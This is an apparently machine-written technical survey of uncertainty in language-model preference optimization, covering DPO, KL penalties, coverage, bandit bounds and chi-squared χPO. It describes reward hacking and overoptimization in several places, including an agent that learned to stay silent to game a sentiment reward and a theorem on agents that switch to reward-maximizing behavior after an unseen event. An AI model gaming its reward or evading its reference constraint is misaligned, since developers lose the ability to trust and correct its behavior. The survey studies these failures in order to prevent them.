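# Optimism and pessimism in online and offline preference optimization for language models

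## What is preference optimization, and why does uncertainty matter in it?

Preference optimization is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. A labeler, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. This stage comes after developers have trained the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text and fine-tuned it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Much of the method's appeal is that judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

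No set of comparisons covers everything a model might write, so every method makes some assumption, deliberately or not, about responses the data barely covers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act for reward, the standard recommendation depends on whether more data will come. If none will, the learner should be pessimistic and treat poorly known options as if they were bad. If it can try an option and observe the result, it should be optimistic and treat poorly known options as if they were good.

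### From comparisons to a reward

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A preference dataset is a list of such triples, each containing a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser).

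To turn the list into something a model can maximize, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of winning. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula follows if the labeler perceives each reward with an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution.

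The developer then fits the reward by maximum likelihood, finding the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset.

This formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to the student, for example, leaves each predicted choice the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each response a probability for a given prompt. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in the standard pipeline. It matters when a method favors reward functions that give high values, because adding a constant raises those values without changing the fit to the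 data. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by requiring the average reward under a fixed distribution of responses to be zero.

A more basic limit of the Bradley-Terry model is that no reward function can reproduce cyclic preferences, which can arise even when every labeler is consistent. If three labelers rank three responses in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then as a group they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each time by two votes to one. Most of the theory of optimism and pessimism for language models still assumes Bradley-Terry, and its guarantees hold only as far as that assumption does.

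### The KL-regularized objective

With a fitted reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to find the policy with the highest average reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

maximize the average of r(x, y) over responses from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The strength β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual justification that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output.

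This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective reduces it, for each prompt, to β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π = π_r maximizes the objective.

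Suppose the student's question had two possible replies, a blunt one that the reference model gave with probability 0.9 and a polite one that it gave with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the polite reply's reward was higher by 1. The solution then gives the polite reply 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25.

### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every text the model could produce. Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore approximates the solution by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy.

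Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids that loop. The rearranged equation above writes the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

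The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so no separate reward model is needed. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, more strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

The shortcut lets a perfect DPO fit put most of its probability on a response that no labeler ever saw. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives a third none, and the data consist of one comparison, which the first response wins against the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has probability zero, so the third can receive most of the probability as long as the first keeps some. The exact solution of the KL-regularized problem would give the third response no probability, because the reference model gives it none. *Correcting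 the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) excludes this exact case by a convention that forbids any probability where the reference model has none. But if the reference model gives the third response a probability of one in a billion, the convention is satisfied and the loss still doesn't depend on how the first and third responses share the probability.

### Offline and online data

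In offline learning, the preference dataset is fixed before training, while in online learning the developer collects new labels on the model's own responses during training. DPO is well suited to offline learning because its loss does not depend on how the responses were generated, so they can come from another model, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out. DPO also works online. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the current model generates a batch of responses, an annotator labels them, and a DPO-style update produces the model used in the next round.

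Generating fresh responses does not by itself make a method online in this sense. Classical RLHF samples from the policy throughout training, but it scores those samples with a reward model fitted once to a fixed dataset. If that reward model is wrong about some kind of response, more sampling will not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues therefore treat this pipeline as offline. They explain that people accept the restriction because fresh feedback is costly and, in many settings, impractical to collect.

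### Coverage

How much a fixed dataset can teach about a policy depends on how often the data contain the responses that the policy would give. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, for data drawn from the reference model:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model did. Small is good. With one prompt the coefficient equals the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over responses.

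In the two-reply example, the reference model itself has the lowest possible value, C = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. C is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a policy that always gives the blunt reply, and 1/0.1 = 10 for one that always gives the polite reply. The KL-regularized solutions have C of about 1.2 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.25, so a weaker penalty gives more reward but worse coverage. If the reference model gave the polite reply only once in a thousand times, a policy that always gave it would have C = 1,000. Among a thousand random pairs of the reference model's replies, about two would then compare a polite reply with a blunt one, down from 180 in the original example.

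### When the learned reward misleads

Overoptimization means that the true quality of a model's responses falls while the learned reward keeps rising. It happens because the learned reward is accurate only near its training data, and maximizing it pushes the policy toward responses whose reward is overestimated.

In reward hacking, a model scores well on the reward or judge used in training in ways the designers did not want, for instance by padding its answers when the judge scores longer answers higher. This can happen even with plenty of data, because the judge will have the same bias in every new batch.

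Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Distinguishing them is useful here because new labels can correct a reward that is wrong for lack of data, but not a labeler who is wrong about what is good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As optimizing against a proxy moved a policy away from its starting point, the policy's gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined.

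How far optimization can safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows like the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, extra divergence brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization. They tested how the gain depends on M using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold reward very well for their smallest proxy, but log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than that it is slow. If the square-root law holds, five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%, which makes it impractical to wait for enough data to remove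 the uncertainty.

### Pessimism and optimism with two arms

The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is the simplest setting for seeing how a learner should handle uncertainty. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the learner tries to find the arm with the highest average. For a language model, an arm is a response, and pulling it means generating that response and observing its reward.

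Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the natural strategy of picking the arm with the highest observed average reward fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1/4. The dataset contains many pulls of Arm 1 and a single pull of Arm 2, which happened to give 1, so the strategy picks Arm 2. More data of the same kind need not help. They prove that for any sample size of 500 or more, there is a bandit problem in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the data and the strategy's average reward is still nearly 0.3 below the best arm's.

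The remedy is to put an interval around each average. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard half-width is b = √(log(2A/δ)/(2N)), where A is the number of arms, N the number of pulls of the arm in question, and δ the accepted chance that some interval misses its true value. For two arms and δ = 0.05 this comes to 1.48/√N. With 400 pulls of Arm 1:

| | Pulls | Observed average | Lower confidence bound | Upper confidence bound |
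|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Arm 2 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.48 | 2.48 |

Arm 2's interval is wider than the whole range of possible rewards because the arm has been pulled only once. A pessimist takes Arm 1 because it has the higher lower bound, while an optimist takes Arm 2 because it has the higher upper bound.

If no more data can be collected, pessimism is the right choice, because wrongly choosing Arm 2 loses 1/4 in reward on every future pull and nothing will correct the mistake. Online, an optimist who makes the same mistake will find out by pulling Arm 2. After about twenty pulls, Arm 2's average will have settled near 1/4 and its upper bound will have dropped below Arm 1's, so the optimist will switch after losing about 5 in total reward. Had Arm 2's true average been 3/4, those same pulls would have revealed a gain of 1/4 on every later round. An online pessimist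 would never have discovered this, because it stops pulling an arm that looks bad and so never updates its estimate. Slivkins (2019) observes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that an arm can have a high upper bound because its average is high or because nobody has explored it much, and either is a good reason to pull it.

An arm with no pulls is the extreme case. The offline algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives it an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, which ranks it behind any arm with a reasonable record. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents an online algorithm that gives an untried arm an infinite upper bound, so the learner always tries it first. The algorithms treat the same arm differently because choosing it offline yields only a reward of unknown size, while choosing it online also yields an observation that can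 improve later choices.

Both rules come with guarantees. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, note that an optimistic choice falls short of the best arm by at most the width of its own interval. So either the choice is nearly as good as the best one, or the interval is wide and pulling the arm provides information. Over T rounds with A arms, the total shortfall grows only like √(AT), so the average per round shrinks toward zero.

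For pessimism the argument takes one line. As long as every interval contains its true value,

r(best) ≤ avg(best) + b(best) = avg(best) − b(best) + 2b(best) ≤ avg(chosen) − b(chosen) + 2b(best) ≤ r(chosen) + 2b(best).

The middle inequality holds because the chosen arm has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the width of the best arm's interval. If the best arm has coverage coefficient C, it supplies about N/C of the N samples in the dataset, so the loss is of order √(C/N).

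The guarantee does not depend on how well the data cover the other arms. Theorists call this single-policy concentrability, meaning that the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match. That policy need not be the best one. It can be the reference model, which has C = 1, so a learner with this guarantee also cannot end up much worse than the model it started from. Guarantees for methods without pessimism typically depend on the largest coefficient among all candidate policies. If the reference model gives the student some bizarre reply once in a million times, that coefficient is at least a million, even though nobody wants that reply.

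Upper confidence bounds are essentially the best possible rule for online bandits, but Rashidinejad and colleagues show that lower confidence bounds are not always the best rule offline. When the best arm makes up more than half of the data, the error falls exponentially fast if you pick the most frequent arm. They show that no single setting of the penalty in lower confidence bounds matches that rate while also doing well on poorer data.

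### From arms to responses

Counting pulls does not work for a language model, because nearly every possible response occurs in the data once or not at all. Mei and colleagues also stress that there is no practical way to compute reliable confidence intervals for the output of a very large neural network. A more general form of the bandit rules uses the set of reward functions that still fit the comparisons reasonably well. Pessimism judges a policy by its lowest score under any function in the set, and optimism chooses what to try by the highest score. With separate arms, this reduces to the lower and upper bounds, and in principle it applies to any class of reward functions. Searching the set directly takes too much computation at the scale of a language model, so training losses use substitutes. One is a KL penalty, which under some conditions amounts to worst-case reasoning about the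 reward. Another is an exploration bonus, a term added to the loss that favors responses about which little is known.

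## In what sense is a KL penalty a form of pessimism?

Every KL-regularized objective equals the outcome of a game against an adversary who can lower rewards but is penalized for doing so. We call this adversarial pessimism. The lower confidence bounds in the bandit example show statistical pessimism, where the worst case comes from the data and becomes milder as pulls accumulate. A KL penalty of fixed strength is pessimistic only in the adversarial sense, so a proof that it guards against an adversary doesn't show that it guards against too little data.

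### The adversary inside the objective

Fix one prompt, and write E_π and E_ref for averages over responses from the policy and from the reference model. The Donsker-Varadhan formula expresses the KL divergence as a maximum over all functions g of the response:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = max over g of { E_π[g] − log E_ref[exp(g)] }.

Now set g = δ/β, multiply by β, and subtract the result from the average reward. The maximum becomes a minimum:

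E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over δ of { E_π[r − δ] + β log E_ref[exp(δ/β)] }.

The left side is the usual objective. On the right, an adversary lowers the reward of each response y by δ(y), and the second term penalizes the adversary for doing so.

To find the worst δ, let ρ be the distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(δ(y)/β). Taking logarithms gives δ = β log(ρ/π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(δ/β)]. With this substitution, the expression in braces becomes

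E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ ρ).

Only the last term depends on δ. It is smallest, at zero, when ρ = π, which means that

δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

up to a constant that cancels. So the adversary lowers the reward of any response that the policy has made more probable than the reference model did, and raises the reward of any response that has become less probable.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this for a family of divergences and for sequential decisions. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) They also replace the penalty on the adversary with a constraint that lets it choose any δ for which E_ref[exp(δ/β)] is at most 1. If the true reward is r − δ for some permitted δ, the policy's true average reward is guaranteed to be at least its penalized score.

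In the example of the student's two replies, the best policy at β = 1 raises the polite reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.23. The adversary responds by lowering the polite reply's reward from 1 by log(0.23/0.1) = 0.84, to 0.16, and raising the blunt reply's reward from 0 to 0.16. Both replies now have the same reward, so changing the policy would not increase the expected reward. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, and it holds at the optimum for every β. The common value is β log Z(x), which also appears in the solution of the KL-regularized problem.

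A small grid world illustrates the sequential case. An agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty makes the policy robust to larger changes of this kind but lowers its guaranteed score.

The changes the adversary can make to the reward depend only on β and the reference model. As Brekelmans and colleagues suggest, an agent could use the penalty to express uncertainty about a reward learned from human preferences, but the identity also holds when the reward is known exactly. Whether the adversary's changes resemble the errors that a particular dataset leaves possible is a separate question.

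### A worst case that follows the data

As labels accumulate, fewer reward functions fit the comparisons, and the worst of them gets closer to the true reward. In a KL-regularized objective, labels affect only the fitted reward, so the penalty stays the same regardless of the number of comparisons.

The student example shows how much the KL penalty can differ from a statistical pessimist's penalty. If the reward gap is 1, a policy that always gives the polite reply gains 0.9 on average over the reference model. As before, the data are random pairs of the reference model's replies, 18% of which compare a polite reply with a blunt one. A statistical pessimist would subtract half the width of the gain's 95% confidence interval from the estimated gain. The KL penalty subtracts β log(1/0.1) = 2.30β.

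| Labeled pairs | Polite against blunt | Statistical deduction | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.58 |

With 100 pairs, statistical pessimism keeps the reference model because the data are too few to show with confidence that the polite policy is better. With 1,000 pairs, it switches to the polite policy. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the penalty outweighs the gain however much data there is, while with β = 0.25 the polite policy already looks better after 100 pairs. The two deductions agree only if β is about 1.7 divided by the square root of the number of polite-against-blunt pairs, so a value tuned to one dataset will be wrong for a dataset ten times as large.

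The penalty also ignores what the labels say. Suppose the only comparison is one that the polite reply won. Maximum likelihood then pushes the reward gap toward infinity, and the KL-regularized solution gives the polite reply with a probability approaching 1, whatever β is. One comparison can't even settle which reply is better, so a statistical pessimist would stay with the reference model. (In practice, early stopping or a bound on the reward keeps the fitted gap finite.)

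The penalty often works tolerably anyway, because distance from the reference model is a rough sign of uncertainty when the data come from that model. Responses that the model rarely produces have few labels. The next section discusses how rough this sign is and whether a chi-squared penalty is a better one.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL regularization penalizes some policies too little and others too much. Its method, PET, puts the pessimism in the reward model instead, fine-tuning it to give a low score, relative to the reference policy, to whichever of 64 sampled responses it currently ranks highest. A second term in the loss requires the model to keep predicting the recorded preferences, which limits how low the score can go.

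They then trained summarization policies of about a billion parameters on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The win rates were as follows, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets:

| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
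| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, the policy collapsed under the ordinary reward but not under the pessimistic one. The policy in the table's lower right corner moved very far from the reference model and was still good, so distance alone doesn't make a policy bad. The table is also decent evidence for the KL penalty, since a penalized policy trained on the ordinary reward came within 0.6 points of the best result. PET's advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the model that supplied the preference labels also scored the outputs. Xu and colleagues' unpenalized policy scored 98.3 on that task, compared with 91.8 for the standard KL-penalized method.

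### When KL is enough, and what "enough" means

A run of theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 asks whether a learner that already has a KL penalty needs statistical pessimism as well. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyze an algorithm that uses both. It puts each arm's lower confidence bound into the usual formula in place of the reward:

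π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((average reward − count penalty)/β).

The formula contains both kinds of pessimism, since the count penalty shrinks with more data and β does not. With n samples, the shortfall is at most of order K/(βn) when β is large, where K is the number of arms times the number of prompts times the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference model's. Once β drops below about √(K/n), the bound becomes √(K/n), as in ordinary offline learning. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

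*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner can drop the count penalty, use its reward estimates as they are, and still have its error shrink like 1/n. This works because KL regularization keeps every candidate optimal policy within a bounded ratio of the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it is under the reference model, so the reference model's data always cover the solution to some degree. But according to Ji and colleagues, the error bound for this method contains the same factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

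Explicit pessimism removes the exponential factor. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines it with a KL penalty, and the amount of data required then grows only linearly with the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same pattern for decisions made over many steps, where the fast rate holds with or without pessimism but only the pessimistic version avoids the exponential dependence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier results that the only other way to avoid the factor is to have data that cover every candidate policy.

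So a strong KL penalty can be enough, but as the penalty weakens, the guarantee becomes useless long before the method has to fail. These papers, however, measure the shortfall on the KL-regularized objective, which counts the penalty as part of the goal. In the student example at β = 1, a learner with no shortfall by that measure gives the polite reply only 23% of the time. If the developer wants the policy with the highest true reward and added the penalty only to protect against errors, the fast rates apply to an easier problem than the developer's.

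### Rewards with heavy tails

Those results also assume that rewards are bounded or close to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what a KL penalty can do when the learned reward sometimes takes extreme values. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

Their condition concerns how often the reference model's responses receive a very high learned reward. The reward is heavy-tailed if

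exp(tx) × P(U > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

so that the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential. The theorem says that if U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy whose average learned reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε.

The proof picks a high threshold and makes the responses above it more common. Suppose the reference model gets a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses, and otherwise matches the reference model, gains 15 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the gain is still 15, but the KL divergence drops to 0.0003. If the tail were exponential,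 with probability exp(−x), the same method would need a KL divergence of about 10 to gain 10.

The penalty fails here because the adversary lowers the reward of the rare responses by only β log(π/π_ref), which is about 16β in the first version of the example. That is small compared with a reward above 1,000. In fact, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

The effect on true utility depends on where the high rewards come from. If V is light-tailed and the extremes are due to error, a policy of this kind can reach any learned reward while its true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They also prove that a KL penalty is sufficient protection if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper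 limit, because the true utility of the KL-regularized optimum then grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Language models seem closer to the light-tailed case, though not to the independent one. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models and found mostly bell-shaped distributions, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Rewards over a finite set of texts can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can come close enough for the argument to matter.

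But these reward models still get overoptimized, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true utility are dependent. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility and is never heavy-tailed, but occurs only in responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then favors middling responses with large errors, and true utility ends up no better than average.

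*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence of order α. This divergence averages a power of the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes rare responses with a huge ratio much more than KL does. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in learned reward when tails fall like exp(−x^θ) for any θ > 0. This includes many heavy tails, but not the 1/x³ tail in the example above.

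Zhang and colleagues made the reward tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. The contrast was similar in a second test, where the policy attacked a real reward model with meaningless token sequences. Some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because both penalties used the same β and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for these orders. The attack still shows that optimization can find a heavy tail in a reward model that ordinary sampling would not reveal, a question Kwa and colleagues had left open.

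### A reference model that is itself a guess

The uncertainty discussed so far is about the reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider uncertainty in the reference model. This model is supposed to represent people whose conduct the developer trusts, but it only imitates them, and its predictions of what they would do in new situations are uncertain.

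Good training makes the imitator close to the trusted people it imitates, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the imitator, but the policy can still be far from the people because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

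Cohen and colleagues' main theorem bounds the KL divergence an agent needs to exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable account of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each such program has a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then switches to maximizing the agent's reward. If the event is simple to describe, the variant is only a few bits longer. Past data can't distinguish the variant from the original, because the event has never occurred. The imitator must therefore give some weight to the switch, so an agent that waits for the event and then switches incurs a limited, one-time increase in KL divergence. That increase is bounded by the program lengths needed to describe the reward, the event and one further number, plus a constant.

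More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events will have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget can't grow faster than this complexity.

Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher, using Mixtral as the reference model and rewarding positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per 256-token episode. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so the agent used most of its budget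 on the first few empty turns and very little afterwards. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral without this training as the better teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent.

A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do consistently what the reference model does about once in 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would meet a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. Longer episodes didn't make the silence rarer, which is why they advise developers to watch the total KL divergence and not the amount per token. They caution that this is limited confirmation of their theorem, because the ideal imitator is far from any real model, and because the silent strategy was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the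 theorem relies on reward-maximizing strategies being simple. The experiment does support the claim that a small KL budget is enough for an agent to push an imitator into simple behavior that people would hardly ever show.

In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the text would have to look normal. The reader said the idea still needed testing.

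Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator statistically pessimistic. It keeps a set of models of the trusted people that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, the imitator's probability for an action never exceeds the probability that the people would take it. A policy within b nats of this imitator is then also within b nats of the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a human for help. These requests become rare over time. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

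In later work by one of them, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, caution again comes from the agent's beliefs about reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but who believes that a large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes because it has much to lose and no evidence that they are safe. Unlike a KL penalty of fixed strength, this caution depends on what the agent has observed.

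## Why can a KL penalty fail on offline data, and does a stronger penalty help?

A KL penalty can fail on offline data because it may stay small while the policy moves to responses whose learned rewards are mostly guesswork. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the possible error in the reward. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO and has a much stronger theoretical guarantee. In experiments, its performance degrades far less than DPO's when training runs too long or β is too small. At ordinary settings, its advantage is small and inconsistent.

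### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

Suppose a developer fits a reward to comparisons between the reference model's responses. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error over the reference model's responses. (Strictly, e is the error in a difference between two rewards, but the argument is the same.) To get the average error under another policy, weight each response by the ratio π/π_ref and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

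E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) × |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) × √(E_ref[e²]) = √C(π) × ε.

So the coverage coefficient C(π) determines how much the error can grow. An error proportional to π/π_ref reaches the bound, so nothing tighter is possible without knowing more about the error. The chi-squared divergence is the same coefficient, shifted and halved:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = (C(π) − 1)/2.

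The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can be small even when the reward error could be large. Suppose the reference model gives some reply once in a million times and the policy gives it once in a hundred, with the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but C(π) is 101, so the average reward error could be ten times as large as on the reference model's own responses. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers the policy's score by 0.008, while a chi-squared penalty lowers it by 5.

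The KL and chi-squared divergences nearly agree when the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is close to 1 for every response. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), KL regularization is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the difference is well controlled if the candidate policies can't move far from the reference model. A stronger penalty should therefore matter mostly after a policy has moved far from the reference model.

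### Changing one line of DPO

χPO starts from the usual objective with both penalties:

maximize E_π[r] − β χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The two penalties together are β times the reference model's average of f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so r(x, y) − β f′(z) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Since f′(z) = z + log z, this gives

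r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss for a winner and a loser with ratios z_w and z_l is

−log σ( β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l) ), with the link function φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses φ(z) = log z. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward.

The KL term makes this derivation work. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the link function would be z, which stays finite as z falls to zero. The best policy could then give a poor response zero probability, and we could no longer recover that response's reward from the policy. The KL term adds a logarithm, which goes to minus infinity at zero, so the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. The weight on the KL term hardly matters for the theory, since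 Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for φ(z) = z + γ log z with any γ above 0 and up to 1.

### A limit on how far the policy can move

The new link function also limits how much more probable a response can become. The ratios average 1 under the reference model, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and φ is at most 1 there. If rewards span a range R, φ can be at most 1 + R/β anywhere else. Where z is above 1 its logarithm is positive, so z itself is at most 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1:

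| β | Largest ratio, KL only | Largest ratio, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

In the other direction there is little difference. Both penalties let a response's probability fall to roughly exp(−R/β) of its original value.

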